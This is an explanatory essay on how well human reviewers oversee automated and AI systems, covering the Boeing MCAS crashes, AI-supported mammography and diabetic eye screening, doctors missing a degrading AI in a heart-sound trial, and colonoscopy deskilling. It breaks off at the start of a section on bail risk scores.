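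On 29 October 2018 that sensor was faulty on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The captain countered it more than twenty times before handing over to the first officer. The aircraft then dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The previous evening, another crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft and landed safely after switching off the motor that moved the tail, a solution the pilots on the next flight did not find.

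Boeing and the FAA then reminded pilots of the switches that cut off the motor. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines crew used them after another false sensor reading. At high speed, the pilots couldn't manually turn the wheel that moves the tail, so they had lost much of their ability to overrule the software even though they still had the authority to do so. They restored power to the motor, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and 157 people died.

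### What separates TCAS from MCAS

Redundant equipment is only part of the difference between TCAS and MCAS. An aircraft normally carries a single TCAS unit, and airlines may fly for up to ten days with it out of service. If it stops working, the crew still has the controller and is no worse off than before TCAS existed. When the MCAS sensor failed, the software steered a sound aircraft towards the ground, although the second sensor could have exposed the error. TCAS can also issue a wrong advisory if a transponder reports the wrong altitude.

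TCAS and MCAS also both had narrow tasks, so a narrow task alone does not guarantee safety. But a TCAS encounter usually ends within a minute, and the original TCAS left the flying to the pilots. MCAS could activate repeatedly, and each time it could move the tail further than a pilot could easily counteract with the control column.

TCAS and MCAS differ more clearly in how they were tested. Investigators could replay the Überlingen collision with the TCAS logic and establish that its advice would have worked, and researchers can check its performance against years of radar data. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise and counter an unwanted MCAS activation within about four seconds, but its simulator tests did not reproduce the false sensor reading together with all the other alarms it would set off. As with Uber's delayed braking in Tempe, the designers relied on a human response they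 had not tested under realistic conditions.

The Lion Air pilots did not know that MCAS was counteracting their inputs, because Boeing had left it out of their manuals. The Tupolev's pilots had at least passed a TCAS course, though they had never practised responding to an advisory in a simulator. Before the MAX returned to service in late 2020, Boeing made MCAS compare both sensors, limited it to one activation per event, and reduced its power so that pilots could always overcome it with the control column. The FAA also required pilots to train for it in a simulator.

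## Screening images that a doctor must read

Screening programmes look for disease in people who feel well, so nearly all the images they produce are normal. US law requires a doctor to interpret every mammogram, an X-ray used to look for breast cancer. Since 2018, US regulators have allowed an AI system to give results for diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting the images. Both tasks allow more time than the seconds a pilot has to respond to a collision warning. But a missed cancer may not be discovered for two years, and a patient who waits weeks for a result may never return for treatment.

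### Who must read a mammogram

The eCFR's *Quality standards*, which set the US rule, allow only licensed physicians with special training to interpret mammograms. Before working alone, a doctor generally needs 60 hours of education in mammography and 240 examinations read under supervision within six months. To stay qualified, the doctor must read at least 960 every two years. Each report must name the doctor who interpreted the images, so a clinic cannot issue a result that comes from software alone.

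These requirements measure experience rather than accuracy. Screening finds roughly five or six cancers per 1,000 women, so a doctor who reads only the minimum will see about five or six in two years. Doctors must also take part in an audit of outcomes, but the rule doesn't require them to catch a minimum share of cancers.

According to Imaging Technology News (2018), regulators can approve an alternative standard if it is "at least as effective" as the one it replaces. An alternative standard probably could not remove the doctor altogether, because the law behind the rule, as the FDA describes it, itself calls for qualified physicians to interpret the images. The FDA's clearance terms for mammography software also suggest that a doctor would still be needed. For example, the clearance text for MammoScreen 4, in a database run by Innolitics, describes the product as an aid to radiologists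 and warns against basing decisions about patients solely on its analysis.

In Europe, the demand for human readers comes largely from the screening programmes. European guidelines recommend that two doctors read each mammogram, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* explains that Germany's programme is one of many that require two independent radiologists to do so. Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not itself require a doctor to approve each result.

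### The Swedish trial

The best evidence on whether two doctors are necessary comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms. In the standard group, two radiologists read each examination without AI. In the other group, an AI system first scored each examination for risk. One radiologist read those with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

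Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported the full results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026). The detection rates in the first row below come from a review, *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
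| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists also had 44% less reading work in the interim results, according to ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*.

The 12% fall in cancers diagnosed between screenings was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. Gommers and colleagues designed the trial to rule out a rise of more than 20%, and it did.

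Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer appeared before the next screening. On these figures, most of the additional cancers would not have caused symptoms within two years. The next screening would probably have found some of them, when they might have been harder to treat. Others may never have harmed the woman, in which case finding them led to needless treatment. Somewhat reassuringly, screening with AI was better at finding invasive cancers but not in-situ ones, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue and are more likely to stay harmless.

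Doctors still read every image in the trial, so its results support reducing the number of human readings, but not removing the human reader. The arrangement can cut readings by at most 50%, because sending a share r of examinations to one radiologist instead of two reduces the number of readings by r/2. A 44% cut means that about 88% of examinations had a single reader. In the United States, where the rule requires only one doctor per examination, the Swedish arrangement would save no required readings.

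American clinics could still gain accuracy from AI support. AI-STREAM was a study in South Korea's national screening programme, where one radiologist reads each examination. AI support raised detection from 5.01 to 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women without significantly increasing the number called back for more tests.

### Doctors who believe the AI, and doctors who don't

An AI's suggestion can also mislead the person who is supposed to check it. In a 2023 experiment, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess mammograms with AI suggestions, some of which were deliberately wrong. The radiologists were much less accurate when the suggestion was wrong. Even the most experienced were affected, though less than the others. The Swedish trial is better evidence of the AI's overall effect, because its AI made errors only as often as it would in ordinary use.

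One possible remedy is to tell the doctor how far to trust each suggestion. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes software that does this. In research presented at a radiology conference, the software had a sensitivity of 93%, and 94.6% of its negative results were correct. The second figure would be low for ordinary screening, where a doctor who declared every woman healthy would be right more than 99% of the time. The test images almost certainly included far more cancers than a screening clinic sees, and doctors may pay less attention to a reliability score when nearly every image is normal.

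Doctors can also go wrong by dismissing an AI that is right. Germany's programme found only about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016 despite having two readers, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. Software can flag some of the cancers that two readers miss. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, a 2023 analysis of old mammograms, included 305 cancers diagnosed between screenings in women whose earlier mammograms doctors had cleared. The AI gave 122 of those earlier mammograms, or 40%, its highest risk score.

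It doesn't follow that showing doctors the score would have saved those 122 women from a late diagnosis, because the AI also gave its highest score to about 9% of the women without cancer. Combining these shares with the Swedish cancer rates gives a rough idea of what a doctor would face:

1. Among 10,000 women, about 18 develop cancer between screenings.
2. The AI gives about 7 of those women its highest score.
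3. It gives the same score to about 900 women who do not have cancer.
4. A doctor who has cleared all of these images and then sees the scores would be right to reconsider in about one case out of 130.

A doctor who learns that the alarm is nearly always false will tend to ignore it, including in the seven cases that matter. The doctor's wrongful override rate would be tiny across all images, but each of the seven overrides could have serious consequences.

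ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish trial, used a procedure that makes such dismissals harder. Two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score was above a set limit, the examination went to a consensus conference even when neither radiologist had selected it. This combination did better than two radiologists alone, but it added work. No single reader could dismiss a high score without discussion, and the AI couldn't influence the readers' first opinions.

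A French study had AI recheck mammograms that doctors had classified as normal or benign. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Michael Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses this study and a Norwegian proposal that would reduce doctors' workload much further.

### Letting AI clear the low-risk images

Norwegian researchers tested a commercial AI on 30,724 three-dimensional mammograms. They estimated that using it to sort examinations could reduce human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. A programme in which two doctors read every examination can cut their reading by more than half only if it leaves some examinations to the AI alone.

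The 2023 Norwegian analysis shows how the number of missed cancers depends on where a programme draws the line. It used an older form of mammography and scored each examination from 1 to 10. The sample contained 949 cancers that doctors had found at screening:

| Scores that the AI clears alone | Cancer-free examinations that no doctor reads | Screen-detected cancers missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 24% | 3 (0.3%) |
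| 1 to 5 | 58% | 15 (1.6%) |
| 1 to 7 | 73% | 26 (2.7%) |
| 1 to 8 | 82% | 41 (4.3%) |
| 1 to 9 | 91% | 69 (7.3%) |

Letting the AI clear examinations with the lowest score would therefore remove about a quarter of the reading and miss three of the 949 cancers. Letting it clear scores up to 9 instead of 8 would remove another 9% of the cancer-free examinations but miss 28 more cancers. Two radiologists would not reliably have agreed on the cancers scored below 10 either, since 21 of those 69 were picked out by only one of the two readers.

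Whether any of these policies is acceptable depends on what the radiologists would do with the time saved. Suppose 100,000 women attend screening, and two doctors reading every image would find 500 cancers. A policy that misses 2.7% of those cancers would miss about 14 and save 140,000 of the 200,000 readings, or roughly 10,000 readings for each missed cancer.

That comparison makes the AI look better than it should, however, because a programme could save 44% of the readings by copying the Swedish trial, with no sign that it would miss more cancers. Going from 44% to 70% saves only another 52,000 readings, or about 3,700 for each missed cancer. In a study that *ESR Essentials* cites, radiologists took nearly two and a half minutes per examination. At that speed, 3,700 readings take about 150 hours, and everyday screening is probably faster.

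A programme with enough radiologists should probably pay for those hours. In a country with so few radiologists that many women are not screened, they could find more cancers by spending the same hours on other work, such as examining women whom the AI has flagged. The 14 women would still be worse off, and the programme would owe them an honest explanation of the policy before they decided whether to attend.

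Some evidence suggests that AI could do more of the work alone. In ScreenTrustCAD, AI as the only initial reader led to 98% as many cancer diagnoses as two radiologists (range 93% to 104%). But radiologists still discussed the examinations it flagged, so the trial did not test a programme without doctors. AI has often been more accurate than individual radiologists in laboratory-style studies, but *ESR Essentials* notes that its accuracy was similar to that of doctors' original readings in real screening programmes.

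These retrospective studies also cannot show the effect of a faulty update. If an update made the AI give low scores to a common type of tumour, the rise in cancers diagnosed between screenings might take a year or more to become obvious. Reading a random sample of cleared images would not expose the problem quickly either, because at the rates above, a doctor would have to read about 5,000 of them to find one cancer that the AI had missed in normal operation. Testing each update on a large collection of known cancers would be much faster.

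### An eye test without a doctor

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, often causes no symptoms until it is advanced, but early treatment can frequently prevent blindness. Screening requires photographs of the retina and a person or an AI system to interpret them.

IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised in 2018 and which is now called LumineticsCore, interprets the images itself. A clinic employee who need not be an eye specialist takes the photographs. The software checks whether they are good enough to read, then reports whether diabetic eye disease is present. It was the first autonomous AI medical device that the FDA approved, according to *Implementing an artificial intelligence system into a diabetic eye screening programme*. In the trial that supported the decision, it detected the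 disease in 87% of the adults who had it and correctly cleared 91% of those who did not.

No one approves the result, but patients who test positive still have to see an eye doctor before treatment, and the doctor can correct a false alarm. Nobody checks the negative results, so a missed case remains undetected until the next screening or until the patient's sight deteriorates.

*Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of the system in 164 people with diabetes aged 8 to 21, outside its approved age range. The paper's author affiliations include Digital Diagnostics, which makes the system. Half the participants had the AI test during a visit to their diabetes clinic. The others received a referral to an eye doctor and a scripted explanation of why they should go.

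All 81 people in the AI group completed an eye examination, compared with 18 of 82 (22%) in the other group within six months. Part of this difference arose because the AI group could be tested on the spot while the other group had to make another trip, but patients in ordinary care also have to make that trip.

The AI reported disease in 25 people, and 16 of them (64%) saw an eye doctor. A retina specialist who reviewed the photographs judged that the AI had missed no one and had correctly cleared 78.9% of those without disease. These rates imply that 10 of the 81 had the disease. If the other group was similar, about ten of its members also had the disease. None of the 18 people in that group who saw an eye doctor had it, so the referrals apparently found none of those cases.

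The trial is evidence against requiring a separate appointment, but it did not test having a doctor read the photographs later. Wolf and colleagues considered using that as the comparison but chose an eye doctor's examination because it is the standard of care.

### Patients lost while waiting for a reading

Two African trials come closer to measuring the harm from waiting for a human reader. *Artificial Intelligence for DR detection in LMICs*, from the International Centre for Eye Health, describes a trial of 2,378 people at 24 hospitals in Tanzania. Half received an immediate AI result and advice from a health worker. In the standard group, a health worker at another hospital assessed the photographs, and staff phoned patients with the result. The trial's protocol, *Artificial intelligence-supported diabetic retinopathy screening in Tanzania*, gives the typical wait for that call as two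 to four weeks.

Among people whose disease was serious enough to refer, 35.9% of the AI group attended a specialist clinic within eight weeks, compared with 18.2% of the standard group. Those in the AI group who attended also went sooner, after an average of 10.9 days versus 36.9 in the standard group.

The speed of the result may not explain the whole difference. The AI group also received advice in person, which may persuade people better than a phone call. But a clinic could not easily have advised the standard group in person, because those patients had gone home before anyone knew the result.

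*Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* (Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller trial in Rwanda that tried to isolate the effect of the delay. After AI identified 275 people who needed a referral, the researchers randomly assigned them to hear immediately or wait three to five days for a human to assess the images. Of those who heard immediately, 51.5% took up the referral, compared with 39.6% of those who waited.

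These figures give a rough estimate of how accurate an AI must be before skipping the human reader helps patients. Suppose 100 people have the disease and a human reader recognises every case. If 39.6% of them respond to the delayed result, about 40 see a specialist. If an AI recognises only 87 of the 100 but tells them immediately, and 51.5% of those 87 respond, about 45 see a specialist. The AI gets more people to a specialist as long as it recognises more than about 77% of cases (39.6 ÷ 51.5).

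The threshold is uncertain because the Rwandan result was only just statistically significant. If a few days' delay made no difference, the perfect human reader would be better at every level of AI accuracy below 100%. But human readers also miss cases, and many patients wait much longer than five days. A health service would have to measure the accuracy of the system it planned to use. The International Centre for Eye Health's *Comparing AI Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* reports that four commercial systems differed meaningfully when researchers tested them on people in Tanzania.

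Leigh and colleagues pooled six studies and found that people were 1.89 times as likely to take up a referral after AI screening, though the range was wide (1.18 to 3.03). Some of the studies also gave the AI group reminders or phone calls to arrange appointments, which could have raised attendance without AI. Attendance improved most where the alternative was to refer every diabetic patient without screening. Where people already assessed the photographs, AI still raised attendance by about 12 to 24 percentage points.

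Rahmati, Smith and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* and thought immediate results were the most likely reason. Their estimate looks more precise, but it depends heavily on one large group of American patients who were not randomly assigned.

Adding a human check to an AI test can bring the delay back. *Reach and implementation of human and AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening models* describes an Indian project in which human graders assessed every image that the AI had already read, and patients received their reports within seven days. The software could produce a result during the visit, so requiring a human check before anyone told the patient would lose the advantage that the African trials measured. The graders could instead check the images after patients have their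 results, and contact only those whose result they wanted to change.

People who don't get a specialist's examination often have low incomes. In the trial by Wolf and colleagues, 83% of the participants who had never had a diabetic eye examination were on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, compared with 37% of the rest. The participants who had never been examined had also been diagnosed more recently, so they had had less time to be examined, which partly explains the difference.

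### False alarms, unreadable images and other diseases

In the youth trial, 15 of the 25 positive results were false alarms, if the specialist's review was right. A false alarm can frighten a family, take up a day of their time, and use an eye clinic appointment that someone else may need. Referring everyone would still have been a greater burden, because it would have sent all 81 to the eye doctor instead of 25.

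Among adults, the balance is better because the disease is more common and the AI raises fewer false alarms. Suppose 1,000 adults have the test and 100 of them have the disease. At the rates from the 2018 authorisation, the AI refers 87 people correctly and 81 unnecessarily, and it misses 13.

Unreadable photographs can change this calculation greatly. Leigh and colleagues report that the AI could read every image in the youth trial, but could not read 29% and 35% of images in two American studies of adults and 58% in a Thai one. Eye drops that widen the pupil make the photographs clearer but add time and temporarily blur the patient's vision.

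The usual safe default is to refer anyone whose images the AI cannot read. Johns Hopkins clinics did this in *Autonomous AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening at primary care* (Leong, Wolf and colleagues, 2026), a study of 3,745 adults. Referring them protects people whose disease the camera failed to capture, but it can overload specialists. If 35% of the 1,000 adults had unreadable images, referrals would rise from 168 to about 460. A human reader would be more useful for these images than for checking the results the AI gave, because a trained person can sometimes interpret a photograph that the software rejects. The other 65% of patients would still get their results immediately.

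The test can also miss diseases it was not designed to find. The system in the youth trial reports only on diabetic eye disease and image quality. The one in Rwanda also flags other abnormalities in the centre of the retina and an enlarged hollow in the optic nerve, which is a possible sign of glaucoma. An eye doctor could notice these and many other problems during a full examination.

A patient who hears that the AI found no disease may conclude that they don't need a full examination. In the youth trial, 85% of the AI group said they would probably choose the AI test next time, while 57% said the same of an eye doctor's examination. Someone who switches to the AI test from yearly visits to an eye doctor could lose the chance to catch glaucoma early. But most of the people Wolf and colleagues referred to an eye doctor did not go within six months, and for them a test for one disease is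 better than no examination. Clinics can reduce the risk by telling patients which diseases the test does not cover.

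## Doctors checking an AI that gives wrong answers

The AI systems in the mammogram and eye trials were working normally. Oversight rules also rely on the reviewer to notice when a system stops working properly, perhaps after a faulty update or a change of equipment. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested this in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (2026), using an AI whose advice about heart sounds got steadily worse. Most participants did not notice, and their accuracy fell along with the AI's.

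### The heart-sound trial

The 48 participants listened to 40 recordings and classified each as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. They had read that the AI was 96% accurate, but the researchers had edited its answers so that it was right about nine of the first ten recordings, six of the second ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired the sound of one recording with the picture of another, as an extra clue that something was wrong.

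Participants classified 81% of the first ten correctly and 58% of the last ten. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable. The number rose to 18 when the researchers asked directly about changes in it.

Half of the participants, chosen at random, gave their own answer to each recording before seeing the AI's. These first answers did not become significantly less accurate, so tiredness or harder recordings are unlikely to explain the decline. From the second block of ten onwards, participants did worse with the AI's advice than without it.

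Participants also made the results worse while the AI was working well. The AI alone made one error in the first ten recordings, but participants using it averaged 1.9. They must have rejected between 10% and 21% of its correct answers, depending on how often they caught its one mistake.

In the last block they corrected 58% of the AI's errors. Guessing at random would have corrected about half, because there were only two possible answers. Anyone who realised that the AI was always wrong could have scored 100% by choosing the opposite answer.

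Even a reviewer who corrects only 58% of errors is valuable when the AI is wrong every time. Suppose the AI either works as it did in the first block or fails completely, as in the last. Review adds about 0.9 errors per ten cases when the AI works and prevents 5.8 when it fails. If all errors are equally harmful, review reduces total harm only if the AI fails completely in more than about 13% of cases.

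The reviewer would be worth much more if they recognised the failure and stopped the system, but few participants recognised even a complete failure.

The trial has limits. Eighteen participants were final-year medical students and only 11 were experienced doctors, although experience did not appear to affect the results. Participants could not examine the patient, whose other symptoms might have exposed a mistake. The AI's accuracy also fell sharply within 40 recordings, whereas a real fault could last for weeks and give doctors more time to notice. But a real fault may be subtler, and working doctors are usually in more of a hurry.

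Wrong AI advice also reduced accuracy in other experiments. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong advice lowered accuracy below the unaided level. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, even very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46% when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

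### What a doctor sees when an AI fails

A doctor who doesn't learn the correct diagnosis can judge the AI mainly by how often they disagree with it. Suppose a doctor is right about 80% of recordings and makes mistakes independently of the AI. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong:

| AI's accuracy | Expected disagreements in ten recordings |
| --- | --- |
| 90% | 2.6 |
| 60% | 4.4 |
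| 50% | 5.0 |
| 0% | 8.0 |

The early decline is hard to notice because, even when the AI is 90% accurate, this doctor would disagree with it at least four times in about a quarter of sets of ten recordings. Eight disagreements in ten are much harder to miss, but they don't show whether the doctor or the AI is wrong.

Participants seem to have blamed themselves. Those who answered first became less confident in their first answers, although these were about as accurate as before. Average trust in the AI fell more slowly, and was still 3.03 on a five-point scale, just above neutral, in the block where the AI's answers were all wrong.

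Siding with the AI was reasonable in any single disagreement. If the AI really was 96% accurate and the doctor 80%, the AI would be right in six disagreements out of seven. So many disagreements should have raised suspicion, but a busy doctor is unlikely to count them.

A hospital could count how often its doctors disagree with the AI. If 24 doctors each recorded a first opinion on ten different patients, it would have 240 comparisons. A rise in disagreements from 26% to 44% would then be far too large to attribute to chance, even if no individual doctor had noticed it. Schlicker and colleagues also suggest that hospitals and developers may be better placed than doctors to detect malfunctions.

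### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A common proposal for reducing automation bias is to have doctors judge a case before they see the AI's answer, so that they think about the case before the AI can influence them. This did not help in the heart-sound trial. In the last block, participants who judged first got 52% right, while those who saw the AI's answer first got 65% right.

That gap is only about 1.7 times its standard error, so chance could explain it. The trial is a good reason to doubt that judging first solves the problem, but weak evidence that judging first makes things worse.

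The evidence from language models, the technology behind chatbots, is mixed. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) reports that doctors working on hormone disorders rarely abandoned a correct diagnosis when the AI was wrong. But wrong suggestions misled doctors more easily when shown early, which favours having doctors make their own judgement before seeing the AI's. Everett and colleagues compared AI as a first opinion and as a second opinion in a 2026 randomised trial. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), doctors did better with either arrangement than with conventional resources, but they did not clearly do better than the AI alone.

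### When a person and an AI do better together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well people did with the AI. The effect sizes below are differences in average performance, measured in standard deviations:

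| Comparison | Effect |
| --- | --- |
| Person with AI, compared with the person alone | +0.64 |
| Person with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same comparison, where the person was better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same comparison, where the AI was better than the person | −0.54 |

People usually did better with AI than without it, but when the AI outperformed people working alone, adding a person usually made the results worse than the AI's own. The first row is relevant to a hospital deciding whether to give its doctors an AI system. A legislator deciding whether to require doctors to review a system that could work alone needs the comparison with the AI.

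One set of experiments used an AI that was 73% accurate at two tasks. People identifying birds were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI. Requiring human review would have cut errors from 27 to 10 per 100 birds but raised them from 27 to 31 per 100 hotel reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

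AI systems can improve much faster than the people who review them. A mandate for human review adopted when people were better at the task may therefore start to add errors once the AI overtakes them.

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) goes further and infers that better models may lead to poorer outcomes. The meta-analysis does not quite support that. When an AI improves, reviewed decisions can improve too, even if they fall further behind what the AI would have achieved alone. The pooled experiments also compared different systems and tasks rather than following one system as it improved, and their results varied enormously. That variation is a reason to compare each reviewer's performance with that of the particular AI being reviewed, and to repeat the comparison when the AI changes.

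In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as many mandates require. Only three experiments assigned some parts of the work to the person and others to the AI in advance. Their average result was positive, but three experiments were too few to rule out chance.

### What the experiments leave out

A doctor may use the same AI for years and learn where it fails. Most of the experiments gave people no chance to do this. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that only ten included any conditions in which participants learned the correct answers. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases, without practice.

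People and AI together tended to perform better in experiments where people received feedback. Compared with the better of the person or the AI alone, the estimated effect was +0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, though neither was clearly different from zero. The gap was wider when the AI also explained its answers, with estimates of +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. That makes sense, because an explanation is more useful to someone who has learned which explanations accompany mistakes. But none of the experiments assigned feedback at random, so other differences between them may explain the gap.

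Berger and colleagues conclude that the existing research underestimates what people and AI can achieve together. They may be right, but many doctors don't get prompt feedback at work either, for instance because a misdiagnosed patient goes to another hospital. A mandate could be relied on to bring the benefit only if it also provided the feedback, for example by slipping in cases with known answers.

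Vaccaro and colleagues also accept that people may be worth including even where the AI is more accurate overall, if they prevent rare but very harmful mistakes. Few experiments with 30 cases per person could detect that benefit.

### Doctors using language models

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases, some with GPT-4 and some without. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

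More recent trials have found clearer benefits from giving doctors access to AI, but doctors who use it often still do worse than the AI alone. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, asked 101 American generalist doctors to write treatment plans for cases based on real requests for specialist advice. The doctors wrote better plans with access to GPT-5.4, but their plans scored below those of leading models working alone.

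The doctors often left out good recommendations from the AI. If they had added all of its recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than both the doctors' actual plans and the AI's answers to them. So the doctors had useful knowledge that the AI lacked, but they discarded too much of its advice. The scoring may exaggerate this a little, because it was strict about anything a plan implied but didn't state.

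The AI systems were not safe enough to follow without checking either. Depending on the model, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases contained an error that could cause severe harm. More than 80% of these errors were omissions, such as a missing test. A reviewer who only reads the AI's plan is more likely to miss an omission than a harmful drug, which is written on the page. A doctor who drafts a plan first and then compares it with the AI's has a better chance of finding what is missing, even though judging first did not help with heart sounds.

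Another model can also review the AI's answers. Wu and colleagues found that this could reduce harmful errors if the final reviewer was a strong model, and that models from different companies worked better together than models from one company. A hospital that is required to have a human check can still add a model as a reviewer, but the requirement may lead it to think it doesn't need one.

Sources are supposed to make an AI's answers easier to check. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested this with 46 dermatology doctors. The doctors answered multiple-choice questions, saw an AI's answer with its sources, and then decided whether to change their own. Their accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

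In 48 decisions, the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong. What happened next depended strongly on whether the doctor thought a source supported the AI:

| Doctor's view of the AI's sources | Decisions | Doctor kept the right answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No source supports the AI's answer | 25 | 23 (92%) |
| At least one source supports it | 23 | 8 (35%) |

The sources may have persuaded the doctors. But the doctors rated them after seeing the AI's answer, so some may have changed their minds first and then judged the sources more generously. Researchers would have to assign good and bad sources at random to separate these explanations. The study also had no group that reconsidered its answers without AI, so part of the overall improvement may come from taking a second look.

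*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which wrong advice was much less of a problem. Eight pathologists reviewed the same cases with and without AI, at least four weeks apart. They did worse with AI in only 0.6% of observations, and improvements were more common.

That percentage is reassuring about the system as a whole, but it is weak evidence of how well the pathologists resisted the AI's errors, because most of the observations it covers probably involved correct advice. In 93 observations, the pathologist's answer matched a wrong answer from the AI. The pathologist had been right without the AI in 12 of these and wrong without it in the other 81. The AI had therefore misled them only occasionally, but they were also poor at catching its mistakes on cases they found difficult themselves, which limited the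 value of their review because a reviewer helps most when their mistakes differ from the AI's.

### Loss of skill in colonoscopy

All these experiments measure reviewers over hours or weeks, which is too short to show the gradual loss of skill that Bainbridge described. The best-known evidence of such a loss among doctors who use AI is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025).

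In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres introduced an AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen, then used it on some days and not on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 earlier examinations and 22.4% of the 648 later ones. If the AI caused the whole drop, doctors missed adenomas in about one in five of the patients in whom they would previously have found them.

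The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience, so inexperience cannot explain the result. Even with the AI switched on, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, though the difference from the original rate could be due to chance.

However, the centres did not assign patients at random to the periods before and after AI, and other things changed besides the technology. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to examine patients on their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study did not record how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera,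 which is when they do much of the searching.

Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result. Patients in the later period were slightly younger, and adenomas are more than twice as common from the age of 60, but more of the later patients were men, who have more adenomas. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, stayed about the same, so the doctors may mainly have missed less dangerous growths.

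A Norwegian trial did not find a lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before they used AI and 27.2% after they stopped. A small loss is still possible, but the uncertainty range excludes one as large as in Poland, at least on this slightly different measure. The seven less experienced doctors did not get worse either, but the experience they gained during the trial could have hidden a loss.

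The two results may both be right, because the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. The Polish doctors may have got used to the AI pointing things out and searched less thoroughly when it was off. That is more plausible than doctors with decades of experience forgetting within three months what an adenoma looks like. If that is what happened, the decline might be reversible, but that would not help a patient examined on the day the AI fails.

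Schlicker and colleagues suggest that requiring doctors to form their own opinion first might keep them in practice, though this would take more time per patient. That benefit would be a reason to ask for a first opinion even if it doesn't help doctors catch the AI's mistakes that day. None of these studies followed doctors long enough to find out whether it keeps them in practice.

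## Judges and caseworkers who can overrule a risk score

It is hard to tell whether officials improve on a risk score when they overrule it. A later test may show whether a doctor was right to reject an AI's diagnosis, but a judge who jails a defendant with a low risk score never learns whether that person would have stayed out of trouble if released. The available estimates suggest that most bail judges in one American city made things worse by overruling the score, while child protection workers in Pennsylvania and Colorado made some useful corrections.

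### What the score predicts and what the judge decides

After an arrest in the United States, a bail judge decides whether the defendant can go home until the trial. Many states give the judge an algorithm's prediction of how the defendant will behave (McKay, 2025, *Who decides?*), but the judge makes the final decision.

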